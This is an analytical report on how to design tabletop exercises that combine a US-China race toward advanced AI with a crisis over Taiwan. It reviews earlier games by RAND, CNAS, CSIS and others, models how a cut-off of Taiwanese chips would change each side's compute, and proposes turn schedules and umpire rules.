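All the players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency advise the US government, and no team plays China. Players can recommend sabotage or a back channel to Beijing, but nobody decides whether China retaliates or uses the channel. The exercises can therefore show what American officials might want from China, but they provide no evidence about what China would accept.

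The organisers also write the second turn in advance. Whether a group proposes talks with Beijing or a cyberattack, it next hears that an American company claims to have AGI. Players never face the consequences of their own decisions, whereas a commander in RAND's military games can lose an air base through a bad one. These are therefore tabletop exercises rather than wargames, although RAND sometimes calls them games.

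Play also ends when the committee gives its advice, so the president never rejects it, no department has to find the money or people to carry it out, and no company turns the government down. This probably makes the lists of missing capabilities longer than they should be, because players who don't have to pay for anything have little reason to choose between a new cyber unit and backup systems for hospitals. The researchers also ask players what they lacked, so players are almost certain to name something.

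RAND plans to address part of this problem. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may receive a finished playbook to criticise. These runs could test whether what earlier players asked for helps. If a group that knows who attacked still can't agree on a response, better attribution would be less useful than the first four groups believed.

An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did include players representing China, alongside others representing American bodies such as the State Department and the CIA. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the session, which was held in Washington in April 2025 and began with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, along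 with the possibility that China had developed AGI.

That arrangement lets somebody respond to an American move, but the account doesn't describe what the players representing China did. One participant complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. RAND's players said much the same, which gives the point some support, although both organisations deliberately chose crises that no government has experienced and so were likely to find a lack of plans.

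A combined exercise could keep RAND's committee and add a second one in another room to advise China's leaders. One player on each side would have the authority to accept or reject the advice, and an umpire would put the results into the next briefing. This would need about twice as many players and more than two turns, so it would be harder to repeat. A sensible first step would be to run the short version several times to find out which decisions divide the players. The long version could then focus on those decisions, with a China team able to respond.

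## Linking the two crises through the supply of chips

A war over Taiwan could stop deliveries of new AI chips but leave the installed ones in place, so a combined exercise has to track both the computing power each side has installed and the number of new chips it receives each month.

### Who makes AI chips in 2026

Taiwan accounts for more than 90 percent of advanced chip production, according to Fortune (2025), but the share depends on what counts as advanced. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study by Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), puts TSMC's share of logic chips of ten nanometres or smaller at 92 percent, but Taiwan's share of those smaller than 22 nanometres at only 41 percent. The best AI processors are in the ten-nanometre-or-smaller group. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for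 Taiwan*, OpenAI went to TSMC for its first in-house chip, and 150 Taiwanese companies supply parts for Nvidia's next-generation system.

After a processor leaves the factory, the manufacturer still has to package it by joining it to stacks of very fast memory on a shared base. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to figures collected by the research group Epoch AI. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research company IDC, puts the latest target at 125,000 a month.

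Packaging is the weak point in American plans to do without Taiwan. Most of the chips that Nvidia and Apple make in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, t.media reports. Estimates of when TSMC will start packaging in Arizona range from late 2027 (SemiMedia) to some time before 2029. If Taiwan were cut off tomorrow, the Arizona factory could keep making processors, but American companies would struggle to turn them into finished AI chips. Microsoft and others are already evaluating Intel's packaging as a possible substitute.

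Arizona's output is also still small. TSMC's first factory there is increasing production of 4-nanometre chips, and the second was due to receive its equipment at the end of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the second should reach volume production in the second half of 2027 and that TSMC broke ground on a fifth on December 4. TSMC has now promised $265 billion and 12 American plants, including packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

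TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it is building 13 of this year's 25 new plants, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund once estimated that TSMC's foreign plants would contribute less than 10 percent of its output even at full production, as TweakTown's *Taiwan is king* reported. Her estimate predates the latest expansions, so it may be too low for the 2030s, but it is a reasonable ceiling for an exercise set in 2027.

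China makes far fewer AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading designer, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. Together they have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. Nvidia's output for the year is equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent.

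Chinese chip production also depends on Taiwan and its neighbours. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained South Korean memory and processors made by TSMC. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory, mostly from stocks that Epoch expects to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made fast memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

China also gets Nvidia chips through smugglers. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. A war that closed TSMC would stop that supply too. Legal imports matter less at the moment. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing objected, and Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings.

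Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's output, and they describe their assumptions about equipment, permits and workers as optimistic. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests the upper half of that range or longer, since the company had only one factory in production there after about five years of construction. A plant that already has a building and equipment might open within a year, but its owner could hardly rely on help from engineers in Taiwan during a war.

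### Stock and flow in an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The American side has 100 units of compute and adds six a month, five of them from Taiwan. China has 20 units and adds 1.5 a month, of which 0.5 comes from Taiwan.

| Situation | American side | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
| After 12 months of peace | 172 | 38 | 4.5 |
| After 12 months without Taiwan | 112 | 32 | 3.5 |
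| After 12 months without Taiwan or Chinese factories | 112 | 20 | 5.6 |

War slows both sides, but which side gains depends on whether China's own factories keep running. If they do, each side adds one unit a month and the American lead shrinks. If American missiles or a lack of imported materials stop them too, the lead grows, even though the American side has much less compute than it would have had in peacetime.

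The example can also illustrate the AI Futures Project's game in which missiles wrecked data centres and Taiwan became more important. If each side loses half its stock at the start, a month of American additions equals 12 percent of the remaining stock instead of 6 percent. After a year the American side would have 122 units with Taiwan open and 62 without it. Losing Taiwan would therefore reduce its compute by about half, compared with about a third when the data centres were intact.

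The example is unrealistic in two ways. First, the American additions are too small. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a stock of 100 units would grow by about 17 units a month. If five-sixths of those additions came from Taiwan, a year's cut-off would leave the American side with 133 units instead of 300.

Chinese production is also too high in the example. China's own factories make a sixth as much as the American side adds, but Huawei actually makes less than a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia.

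By a rough calculation, a year without new chips in 2027 would only slightly reduce the United States' lead over China in compute. The world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and Nvidia's output for the year would bring it to at least 38 million. About 72 percent of compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At those shares, the United States would have about 27 million and China just under four million, a ratio of seven to one. If the United States then added nothing for a year while Huawei continued at its 2026 rate, the ratio would fall to about six to one.

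Losing Taiwan would probably slow American AI development much more than it would help China catch up in compute. The American lead in AI would still be vulnerable, because the best American models are generally thought to be only months ahead, and a year in which American compute barely grows would give China time to copy American methods, steal a model or find better algorithms.

The starting ratio is uncertain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of only about three to one, though American chips are more powerful on average. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at that time, not counting smuggled chips.

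### A small model of an invasion during the AI 2027 race

In an online post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, StanislavKrym put similar arithmetic into a short computer program. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The program follows OpenBrain and DeepCent, the fictional American and Chinese companies that lead the race in "AI 2027", from May 2025. Its main assumptions are:

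- OpenBrain starts with about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute normally grows 3.4 times a year and DeepCent's five times.
- China invades in March or November 2026, and the flow of new American compute falls to an eighteenth of its earlier level.
- The US government immediately gives OpenBrain its rivals' compute, which multiplies OpenBrain's total by 2.5. China does the same for DeepCent in May 2026.
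- DeepCent steals OpenBrain's best model in January 2027 and draws level.

StanislavKrym modelled the speed of progress as proportional either to compute or to the square root of compute, in which case four times as much compute only doubles the speed. The square-root rule reflects a judgement in "AI 2027" that about half of past progress came from better algorithms.

Under the square-root rule, OpenBrain keeps its lead if nobody steals its model. If someone steals it, OpenBrain leads by three months if China invades in March and by eight months if it invades in November. Under the proportional rule, the two companies have done equal work 37 months after the start if China invades in March, and 41 months after the start if it invades in November. StanislavKrym concludes that an invasion could easily use up the lead OpenBrain needs in the scenario's happier ending, where it slows down to make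 its AI safe.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an invasion would not slow Chinese chip production. StanislavKrym writes that an invasion would force both countries to use domestic chips, but the program cuts only American output and keeps Chinese output growing fivefold every year. By comparison, Epoch expects Huawei's shipments to nearly double in 2026.

Which company has more compute depends on this assumption. In the March version, DeepCent's compute overtakes OpenBrain's in the summer of 2027. If the program also divided Chinese output by 18, OpenBrain would still have about five and a half times as much compute as DeepCent at that point. If Chinese output were not cut but only doubled each year after the invasion, OpenBrain would have about 1.7 times as much.

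The decision to pool American compute is nearly as important. At its normal growth rate, OpenBrain would take nine months to multiply its compute by 2.5, so for roughly that long after the invasion it has more compute than it would have had in peace. An American government could order the same pooling without a war, so an organiser should let the players decide whether to do it instead of building it into the rules.

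The program also leaves out attacks on data centres, and both of its invasion dates have passed. It is still useful as a template because anyone can change a line and see the effect on the results.

### What players did when the chips stopped

Two exercises have directly examined how governments and companies would respond to a chip shortage, which can't be worked out by arithmetic. Neither had a team representing an AI developer.

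CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes an online game that the think tank ran in April 2021 with 30 participants from government, industry and civil society, divided into American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams. The scenario begins in January 2025, when corrupted computer code stops production at three TSMC factories for two months. Nobody knows whether a software fault or a cyberattack caused it.

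Each of the four turns represented a year. Teams chose diplomatic, military, economic and other actions, named a target for each, and explained what they wanted to achieve. The organisers' rules then determined the effect on five measures: public support for the government, the level of technology in each country, the financial health of companies, chip output and chip demand. Actions that two teams took together were more likely to work.

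The China team tried to gain influence over Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war. It used military force alongside other pressure or as a distraction from its longer-term strategy, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. The American team tried to negotiate for advanced factories outside Taiwan, but the talks failed and damaged relations between the two partners. The Taiwan team wanted to keep production at home because it believed the world's dependence on its chips protected the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield".

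TSMC has since invested more in Arizona than those talks would suggest, but it is still building about half its new plants in Taiwan, so the players' disagreement was realistic. CNAS ran the game only once and acknowledges that it represents a single possible future.

The most reusable part of the design is that it separates chip output from demand. Even when a factory works normally, demand for AI chips can grow fast enough to cause a shortage. In a combined exercise, an AI boom could therefore create a crisis without any Chinese naval action.

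The game may also have given China too strong an economic motive. The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) criticised CNAS for overstating how much chips drive the dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations article also notes that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before modern AI, and that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's. If China's leaders expect to do without TSMC, seizing its factories is a poor explanation for an invasion. Organisers have reason to be wary of awarding the China team points for capturing the factories, because some players will then invade to earn those points.

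Martin and colleagues describe a RAND exercise that dealt with a more direct threat. In the scenario, China begins inspecting all cargo to and from Taiwan in 2025. It lets most goods through but bars Taiwan from exporting high-end chips to the United States, because Chinese commanders fear that Washington will use them in new weapons. This is close to the selective quarantine that CSIS's blockade study left out. Players representing the US executive branch, Congress and American industry discussed their responses in separate rooms and then compared them.

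In one version, Taiwan agrees after a year to unify with China, which takes over TSMC without interrupting production. The industry players wanted to keep buying chips and saw hasty action by their own government as the main danger. The government players wanted to immediately protect American designs and limit China's influence.

In the other version, Taiwan refuses to unify but tries to appease Beijing by stopping exports of high-end chips to everyone. China then restricts fuel deliveries until all the island's chip production stops. This time the industry players wanted the government to take over and ration what was left.

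In a combined exercise, an AI company may lobby for calm and resist new controls while it still receives chips, then ask for government help once deliveries stop. An organiser who starts with the chip factories already closed will miss that change.

Some government players suggested stockpiling chips. Martin and colleagues reject this because most high-end chips work only in the product they were designed for. The objection is weaker for AI chips, since Nvidia sells the same processors to many customers and any large data centre could use them. The main obstacle to stockpiling AI chips is that developers want to use every chip now.

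RAND's exercise excluded war and had no teams for China, Taiwan or America's allies. Its conclusion that Washington had only bad options partly reflects this design, since the players couldn't use force and had nobody to negotiate a compromise with. The exercise is better evidence for another finding, that officials didn't understand how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip supply. Many were surprised by how much depended on the island, and their first request was for more analysis.

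In March 2024, Taiwanese think tanks held a tabletop exercise that also covered the semiconductor industry, according to DIGITIMES. It was meant to inform Taiwan's first national security strategy, not to measure the effect on AI.

### Rules an organiser could use

The umpire can update each side's compute once a turn with simple addition:

New stock = old stock − chips destroyed + chips from elsewhere + (normal chips from Taiwan × share getting through)

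The last term, the share of chips getting through, connects the two crises. It is 1 in normal times and 0 if the factories stop or China closes the airspace. The type of crisis suggests how quickly the share falls, and a team playing Taiwan could choose to send more chips to one customer than another.

The umpire can then compare each side's stock with what it would have been in peace. In the invented example, a year without chips from Taiwan leaves the American side with 65 percent of its peacetime compute. AI research would run at 65 percent of its normal speed under StanislavKrym's proportional rule, or 81 percent under the square-root rule.

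The ranges below combine published estimates with judgement. The figures for Taiwan's share, the delay and data-centre losses are inferences that an organiser should be ready to change.

| Setting | Range to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in compute at the start | 3 to 1, up to 7 to 1 | CSIS and Epoch AI |
| Normal American additions each month | 6 to 17 percent of the starting stock | The invented example, and world growth in 2025 |
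| Share of American additions that depends on Taiwan | 90 to 100 percent before Arizona has packaging, 80 to 95 percent afterwards | Arizona's small output and its dependence on Taiwanese packaging |
| Delay before data centres notice a cut-off | Up to two months | Chips in transit and servers under assembly |
| Chinese production during a cut-off | 1 to 4 percent of Nvidia's prewar output, or none if the factories stop | Feith and Epoch AI |
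| Time to replace Taiwan's factories | Two to five years | Martin and colleagues |
| Installed chips destroyed | None, up to half | The organiser's choice of scenario |

Under these rules, a short crisis has little effect on the supply of compute. If half of Taiwan's chips get through for three months, the American side in the invented example has 110.5 units instead of 118, and AI research slows by 3 to 6 percent. Players may still panic, since they don't know how long the crisis will last. The umpire should announce the expected shortage as well as the current one, because companies would start changing their plans as soon as they expected to miss deliveries.

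Closing Taiwan's chip factories would harm the American and Chinese economies as well as reduce both countries' access to compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed as that of the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. A China team that looks only at the AI race may think that closing the factories would do China little economic harm. The organiser should give the team a finance minister, or at least an estimate of the economic losses.

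Before anyone plays, the organiser should run the arithmetic twice, once with the settings that most favour one side and once with those that most favour the other. If the American lead grows in one run and shrinks in the other, the players' decisions can't establish which side a war would help, and the report should state which settings the exercise used.

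## Deciding which crisis causes the other, and how long each lasts

The cause of the war changes the effect of the players' political choices, though not how the chip rules work. Suppose American diplomats offer to slow their country's AI development if China lifts a blockade of Taiwan. The offer might end the crisis if Beijing imposed the blockade because it feared losing the AI race, but it would be almost useless if Beijing acted because Taiwan had just elected a president it regards as a separatist. An organiser therefore has to decide the cause before writing the opening scenario, even if the players never learn it.

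Three assumptions about cause are reasonable. Fear of losing the AI race could cause the war ("race-first"). The war could start for older reasons and then disrupt AI development ("war-first"). Or the two crises could arise separately and coincide.

### When fear of losing the race brings on the war

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes eight scenarios about AGI and world politics. In one, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the AI race leads to a crisis over Taiwan. China's leaders see the growing American lead in AI as a military advantage, while export controls deny them the chips they need to benefit from AI themselves. They come to fear economic strangulation, a weaker hold on power and permanent inferiority. They respond by stepping up their efforts to control Taiwan, perhaps by threatening to take it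 by force. The scenario contains no nuclear exchange, despite its name.

Pavel and colleagues' strongest precedent is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when a government under American sanctions preferred war to decline. They note that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and is deeply tied into the world economy, and that both might restrain it. Their other precedents are weaker. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities show states taking risks to stop a rival's technology, but both targets were far weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons.

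The scenario also assumes that controlling key points in the supply chain is enough to stall a rival's AI, which is doubtful for Taiwan. If a year without new chips cut the American lead in compute only from about 7:1 to 6:1, a well-advised China team might decide that an invasion wouldn't solve its problem. Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for impact rather than probability, and most of the 26 people they interviewed were experts in AI, so the scenario can't be used to judge how likely such a war is.

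The motive is similar in the "AI 2027" scenario. China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to the American advantage in compute, according to the online post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*.

For this motive to be strong enough, China's leaders would have to hold some rather specific beliefs. One, described in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is that an American monopoly on superintelligence would remove the Communist Party from power or end China's standing as a great power. The size of the gap between the two countries matters more than which one reaches superintelligence first. If China stayed nearly level, it might have little to fear, although a small American lead could widen quickly once AI was doing the research.

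Beijing may not think this way. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but doesn't guide the country's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. CNAS also thinks that countries that build AGI could sometimes fail to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence. A Chinese leader who agreed would probably wait.

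A leader who did panic would have less drastic options than an invasion. Jacob Stokes writes in the report that the lagging state could try to sabotage the leading state's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Theft is another option. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. An exercise that omits these options and lets the China team choose only between losing the race and invading Taiwan will produce invasions.

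RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also points towards sabotage. In its simplest model, the United States and China each choose once whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival chooses, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate in such models. All these results are calculated from assumed payoffs, and the sabotage need not involve Taiwan.

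The race-first argument is most persuasive when AI is only an added motive. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says that politics will remain the main factor in China's thinking about Taiwan. But Beijing might see an attack as a way to achieve unification and remove its disadvantage in AI at the same time. That could be enough to persuade a government already close to attacking.

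Players have acted on this kind of fear. In Intelligence Rising, runners-up sometimes attacked the leader, and the game's developers say they have grown more concerned about such attacks, according to Axios. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes another AI-race game, set in 2026, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This announcement is weaker evidence than a China team's decision to invade would be, because it reflects the moderator's beliefs about Beijing.

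The United States could also be the side that fears losing. CNAS recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and Stokes's options include military strikes on Chinese data centres. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions a published scenario in which China blockades Taiwan in 2034 after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. An organiser could combine these ideas by having Washington secretly attack first and letting the China team decide whether to respond by moving against Taiwan.

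### When war comes for older reasons

The argument that war will come first starts with Beijing's desire for Taiwan, which long predates worries about AGI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points to China's new landing barges, its landing exercises with civilian ferries, and drills around the island that could quickly become a blockade. The PLA hopes to be ready for a conflict by its centenary in 2027. Slower growth and an ageing population may persuade China's leaders that their best chance is in the next few years, and Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the post appeared, may want to settle the matter himself.

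The post cites odds from Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, of about 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent for one before 2030. The author thought the first figure might be a bit high. By then, some of the forecasters behind "AI 2027" had moved their middle estimates for superintelligence into the 2030s. The author concluded that a war could easily come before either government took AGI seriously, and complained that AI forecasters seldom allow for a war.

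The AI half of this argument has quickly become outdated. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts.

As of the November update, Lifland and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in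 the past, mostly because of AI.

Expectations of war have moved the other way. American officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption campaigns have set back China's military preparations, and Beijing hopes the result of Taiwan's 2028 election will favor it. The officials see more danger after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party wins again, especially under President Lai Ching-te. Liu (2026) goes further in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, arguing that the 2027 countdown has caused needless panic.

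On current forecasts, superhuman AI research comes before the most dangerous period for Taiwan, the reverse of the order predicted in the post. An organiser who sets a war in 2027 and leaves AI at today's level now needs to justify those choices.

This doesn't make race-first correct, however. The officials expect a delay mainly because of an unready military and an election, neither of which involves AI. A war that started in 2028 over the election result would still be fought for older reasons, even if an American company had built a superhuman AI researcher the year before. Whether race-first is correct depends on whether China's leaders care about that AI researcher, which can't be determined from the dates.

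The AI forecasts may also change again. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4 percent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as Lifland and colleagues now estimate. A scenario that works only if AGI arrives in a particular year could be out of date before participants are invited.

Starting with the Taiwan conflict has a practical advantage because existing military games already do this. CSIS's *Lights Out?* opens with rising tension between the United States and China over Taiwan policy, so an organiser could add AI companies without rewriting the political background.

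It also gives players a decision that a race-first exercise may miss. To end a blockade, Washington might agree to loosen export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Taiwan post suggests that an American government that didn't take AGI seriously might not see this as a major concession, and might even welcome the new customers. An organiser could test that by briefing only half the American teams on what AI may soon be able to do.

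### When the two crises merely coincide

A scenario in which the two crises coincide by chance isn't very improbable. The Manifold odds imply that if China hasn't invaded by the end of 2027, there is about a 19 percent chance that it will do so in the following two years, or roughly 10 percent a year. If an AI breakthrough happened in the middle of that period for unrelated reasons, the chance of an invasion beginning within six months before or after it would be about one in ten. The odds are old and may include some invasions motivated by AI, but they leave out blockades and smaller crises, and counting those would raise the figure.

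This assumption is the best one for studying misunderstandings. If Chinese ships stop freighters in the same week as a Chinese laboratory makes a breakthrough, the American team will probably suspect that the two are part of one plan. The China team knows there is no such plan and has to work out why Washington is reacting so strongly to a customs inspection.

The organisers should roll dice to set the date of the breakthrough. If they choose it themselves, they will be tempted to pick the most dramatic moment, and experienced players will notice.

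### What a war does to the politics of AI

War could also change how governments treat AI, even if the chips kept arriving. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that leaders who recognised the importance of AGI during a conflict could come to treat AI as a weapon and a matter of national survival. In that case, it predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret crash programmes, assassinations, little room for safety research and even less for agreements between the two countries. Enough sabotage by both sides might also delay AGI significantly.

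Attacks on AI development have the clearest support from play, since they occurred in both Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise. But most of the attacks in Intelligence Rising grew out of the AI race itself, and neither game shows leaders changing their minds about AI because of a war over Taiwan.

Safety work also suffered when teams in Intelligence Rising fought, but the companies neglected it in peacetime too, so it is hard to tell how much the fighting contributed.

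The argument about secrecy remains untested. Teams in Intelligence Rising can hide their research from the first turn, which means that the game can't show whether a war would make them more secretive. Assassinations are also only an argument so far, as are crash programmes that begin because of a war. (The crash programme in RAND's Two Moonshots was part of the organisers' script.)

No one has properly tested whether a Taiwan crisis would end talks about AI, either. The United States and China now have such talks to lose, because their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. RAND's Robot Insurgency came closest to testing this. Its players saw that mobilising around Taiwan would make it hard to ask for Beijing's help, but no one played China, so the exercise didn't test whether Beijing would still talk to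 them.

An organiser can test these arguments by recording players' decisions. Every turn, each AI company could write down what share of its compute goes to safety research, and each government could decide whether to attend the next round of talks and what its companies may publish. If companies cut the safety share from 20 percent to 5 percent after the first ship sinks, while companies in otherwise identical runs without a crisis keep it at 20 percent, that would be much better evidence than a player's remark afterwards that the war had made everyone careless.

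### Fitting a war of weeks into a race of years

The existing games simulate time at very different speeds. Turns range from three and a half days in the CSIS invasion game to two years in Intelligence Rising, while a discussion in one of RAND's "Day After" exercises takes about as long as the meeting it simulates.

A three-month round of the AI Futures Project's exercise would contain 26 turns of the CSIS invasion game, and most runs of that game stopped after about six. A compromise of one month per turn would suit neither crisis, because China could land an army before the American team could respond, and three years of AI development would take 36 turns.

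The mismatch shrinks as AI research speeds up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, so three weeks of war would cover about five weeks of progress at the rate without AI's help. If research ran ten times as fast, the same three weeks would cover seven months of progress, and a company could plausibly finish a new model before the fighting ended.

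One solution is a single clock that changes speed. The game moves in three-month turns until somebody starts a military crisis, then in weeks, and speeds up again when the situation settles. This sample schedule for a quarantine takes five and a half hours, not counting breaks:

| Turn | Time in the scenario | Playing time | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October to December 2027 | 45 minutes | Companies divide their compute between new models, customers and safety; governments decide on export controls and AI talks |
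| 2 | January to March 2028 | 45 minutes | Governments respond to Taiwan's election and to news of faster AI research; China decides whether to put pressure on the island |
| 3 | 1–7 April | 30 minutes | China stops the first freighters; Taiwan and the United States choose their response |
| 4 | 8–14 April | 30 minutes | Washington decides whether to ask companies for compute; the companies answer |
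| 5 | 15–21 April | 30 minutes | Both sides decide whether to escalate, negotiate or wait |
| Meeting | 22 April | 60 minutes | Committees in Washington and Beijing advise their leaders after news about AI |
| 6 | 23 April to the end of June | 45 minutes | Teams carry out what the leaders decided; companies revise their plans for new models |
| 7 | July to September | 45 minutes | Governments seek a settlement or prepare for a longer crisis |

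The cause of the war changes how the organiser uses this schedule. In a race-first exercise, the China team has to be free to do nothing in turn 2, or to steal a model instead. If it does either, the game continues in three-month turns, and the absence of a war is a result worth reporting. In a war-first exercise, the quarantine begins on 1 April regardless of what the China team wants. If the crises are meant to coincide, the quarantine also begins on schedule, but a dice roll determines when the AI breakthrough happens.

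The umpire has to scale the rules to the length of the turn. A one-week turn adds about a quarter of a month's chips and a thirteenth of the AI progress that companies would make in three months. The umpire should add up these fractions from turn to turn, because rounding each week down to nothing would stop AI development whenever fighting started. The companies also need options they can carry out in days rather than months, such as lending computers to the Pentagon, shutting off foreign customers or moving a model to a safer data centre.

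If turns suddenly shorten to one week, players will guess that a crisis is coming and start preparing for it. That could distort the results, since Predd and colleagues found that the advice in Two Moonshots depended on how much time players thought they had. The organiser can make shorter turns a less reliable clue by also using them at least once for a false alarm, such as a Chinese exercise that ends on time.

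The other solution is to use two rooms with separate clocks. In an hour, military teams play four one-week turns in one room while companies and officials responsible for AI play a single one-month turn in the other. The umpires then exchange results, so the AI players learn how many chips got through and the military players learn what new AI tools they have. At this pace, CSIS's 20-week blockade would take five hours to play.

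This suits a long blockade better than an invasion, which could be nearly over before the two rooms first shared their results. The military teams would also have only 15 minutes to play each week. That is enough time to follow standing orders, but not to have the kind of long arguments that limited CSIS's free-play blockade runs to between three and five weeks. Players in each room should also be able to interrupt the other room once per turn with news that can't wait until the end of the month. Otherwise, a company team could spend half an hour making plans without knowing that its data centre had just been destroyed.

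## Putting advanced AI inside a Taiwan crisis: exercises that have done it

A few organisers have put advanced AI into a crisis over Taiwan, mostly as a tool for the two sides to fight with. In a July 2026 game, members of Congress defended American ports and railways against a China with powerful AI for cyberattacks. In a game from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, players decided whether an AI system should take over the defence of a group of American warships. Neither game was built to let players speed up or slow down AI development, so an organiser who also wants an AI race has to add one.

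### A weapon in the war or a second contest

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a model that is very good at finding flaws in port software. In an exercise that treats AI as a weapon, players need to know which ports the model can close this week and how quickly the Americans can reopen them. They also need to know who will have the better model in six months, and what they would give up to be ahead, if the exercise treats AI development as a contest.

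The two differ in whether the players' decisions can change how capable either side's AI is later in the game. If they can't, the organisers have set the course of the AI race in advance, however often AI appears in the scenario.

| | AI as a weapon | AI development as a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Typical decision | Whether to let an AI system open fire | Whether to use chips for defence or for training the next model |
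| Who decides | Commanders, security officials, and the operators of ports and power grids | Presidents, company executives and whoever controls the data centres |
| Time before the decision matters | Minutes to weeks | Months to years |
| Effect of losing Taiwan's chips | Small at first, because existing models still run | Later models arrive late or are smaller than planned |

An exercise about a few days of crisis can reasonably treat each side's position in the AI race as fixed, since neither is likely to train a much better model in that time. This assumption becomes a problem if the crisis lasts for months, or if somebody uses the exercise to draw conclusions about the race.

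### The July 2026 exercise for Congress

CSIS ran its exercise on 21 July for members of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to CSIS's announcement, *Congressional Wargame on AI-Enabled Cyber Threats to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), one subject was what it would mean for American security if China obtained "Mythos-level" AI. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is known for its ability to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic had demonstrated it to members of the Homeland Security committee in May.

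The participants included the Republicans Michael McCaul, Eli Crane and Michael Guest and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Reporters had to leave after the opening remarks so that members and their staff could speak freely.

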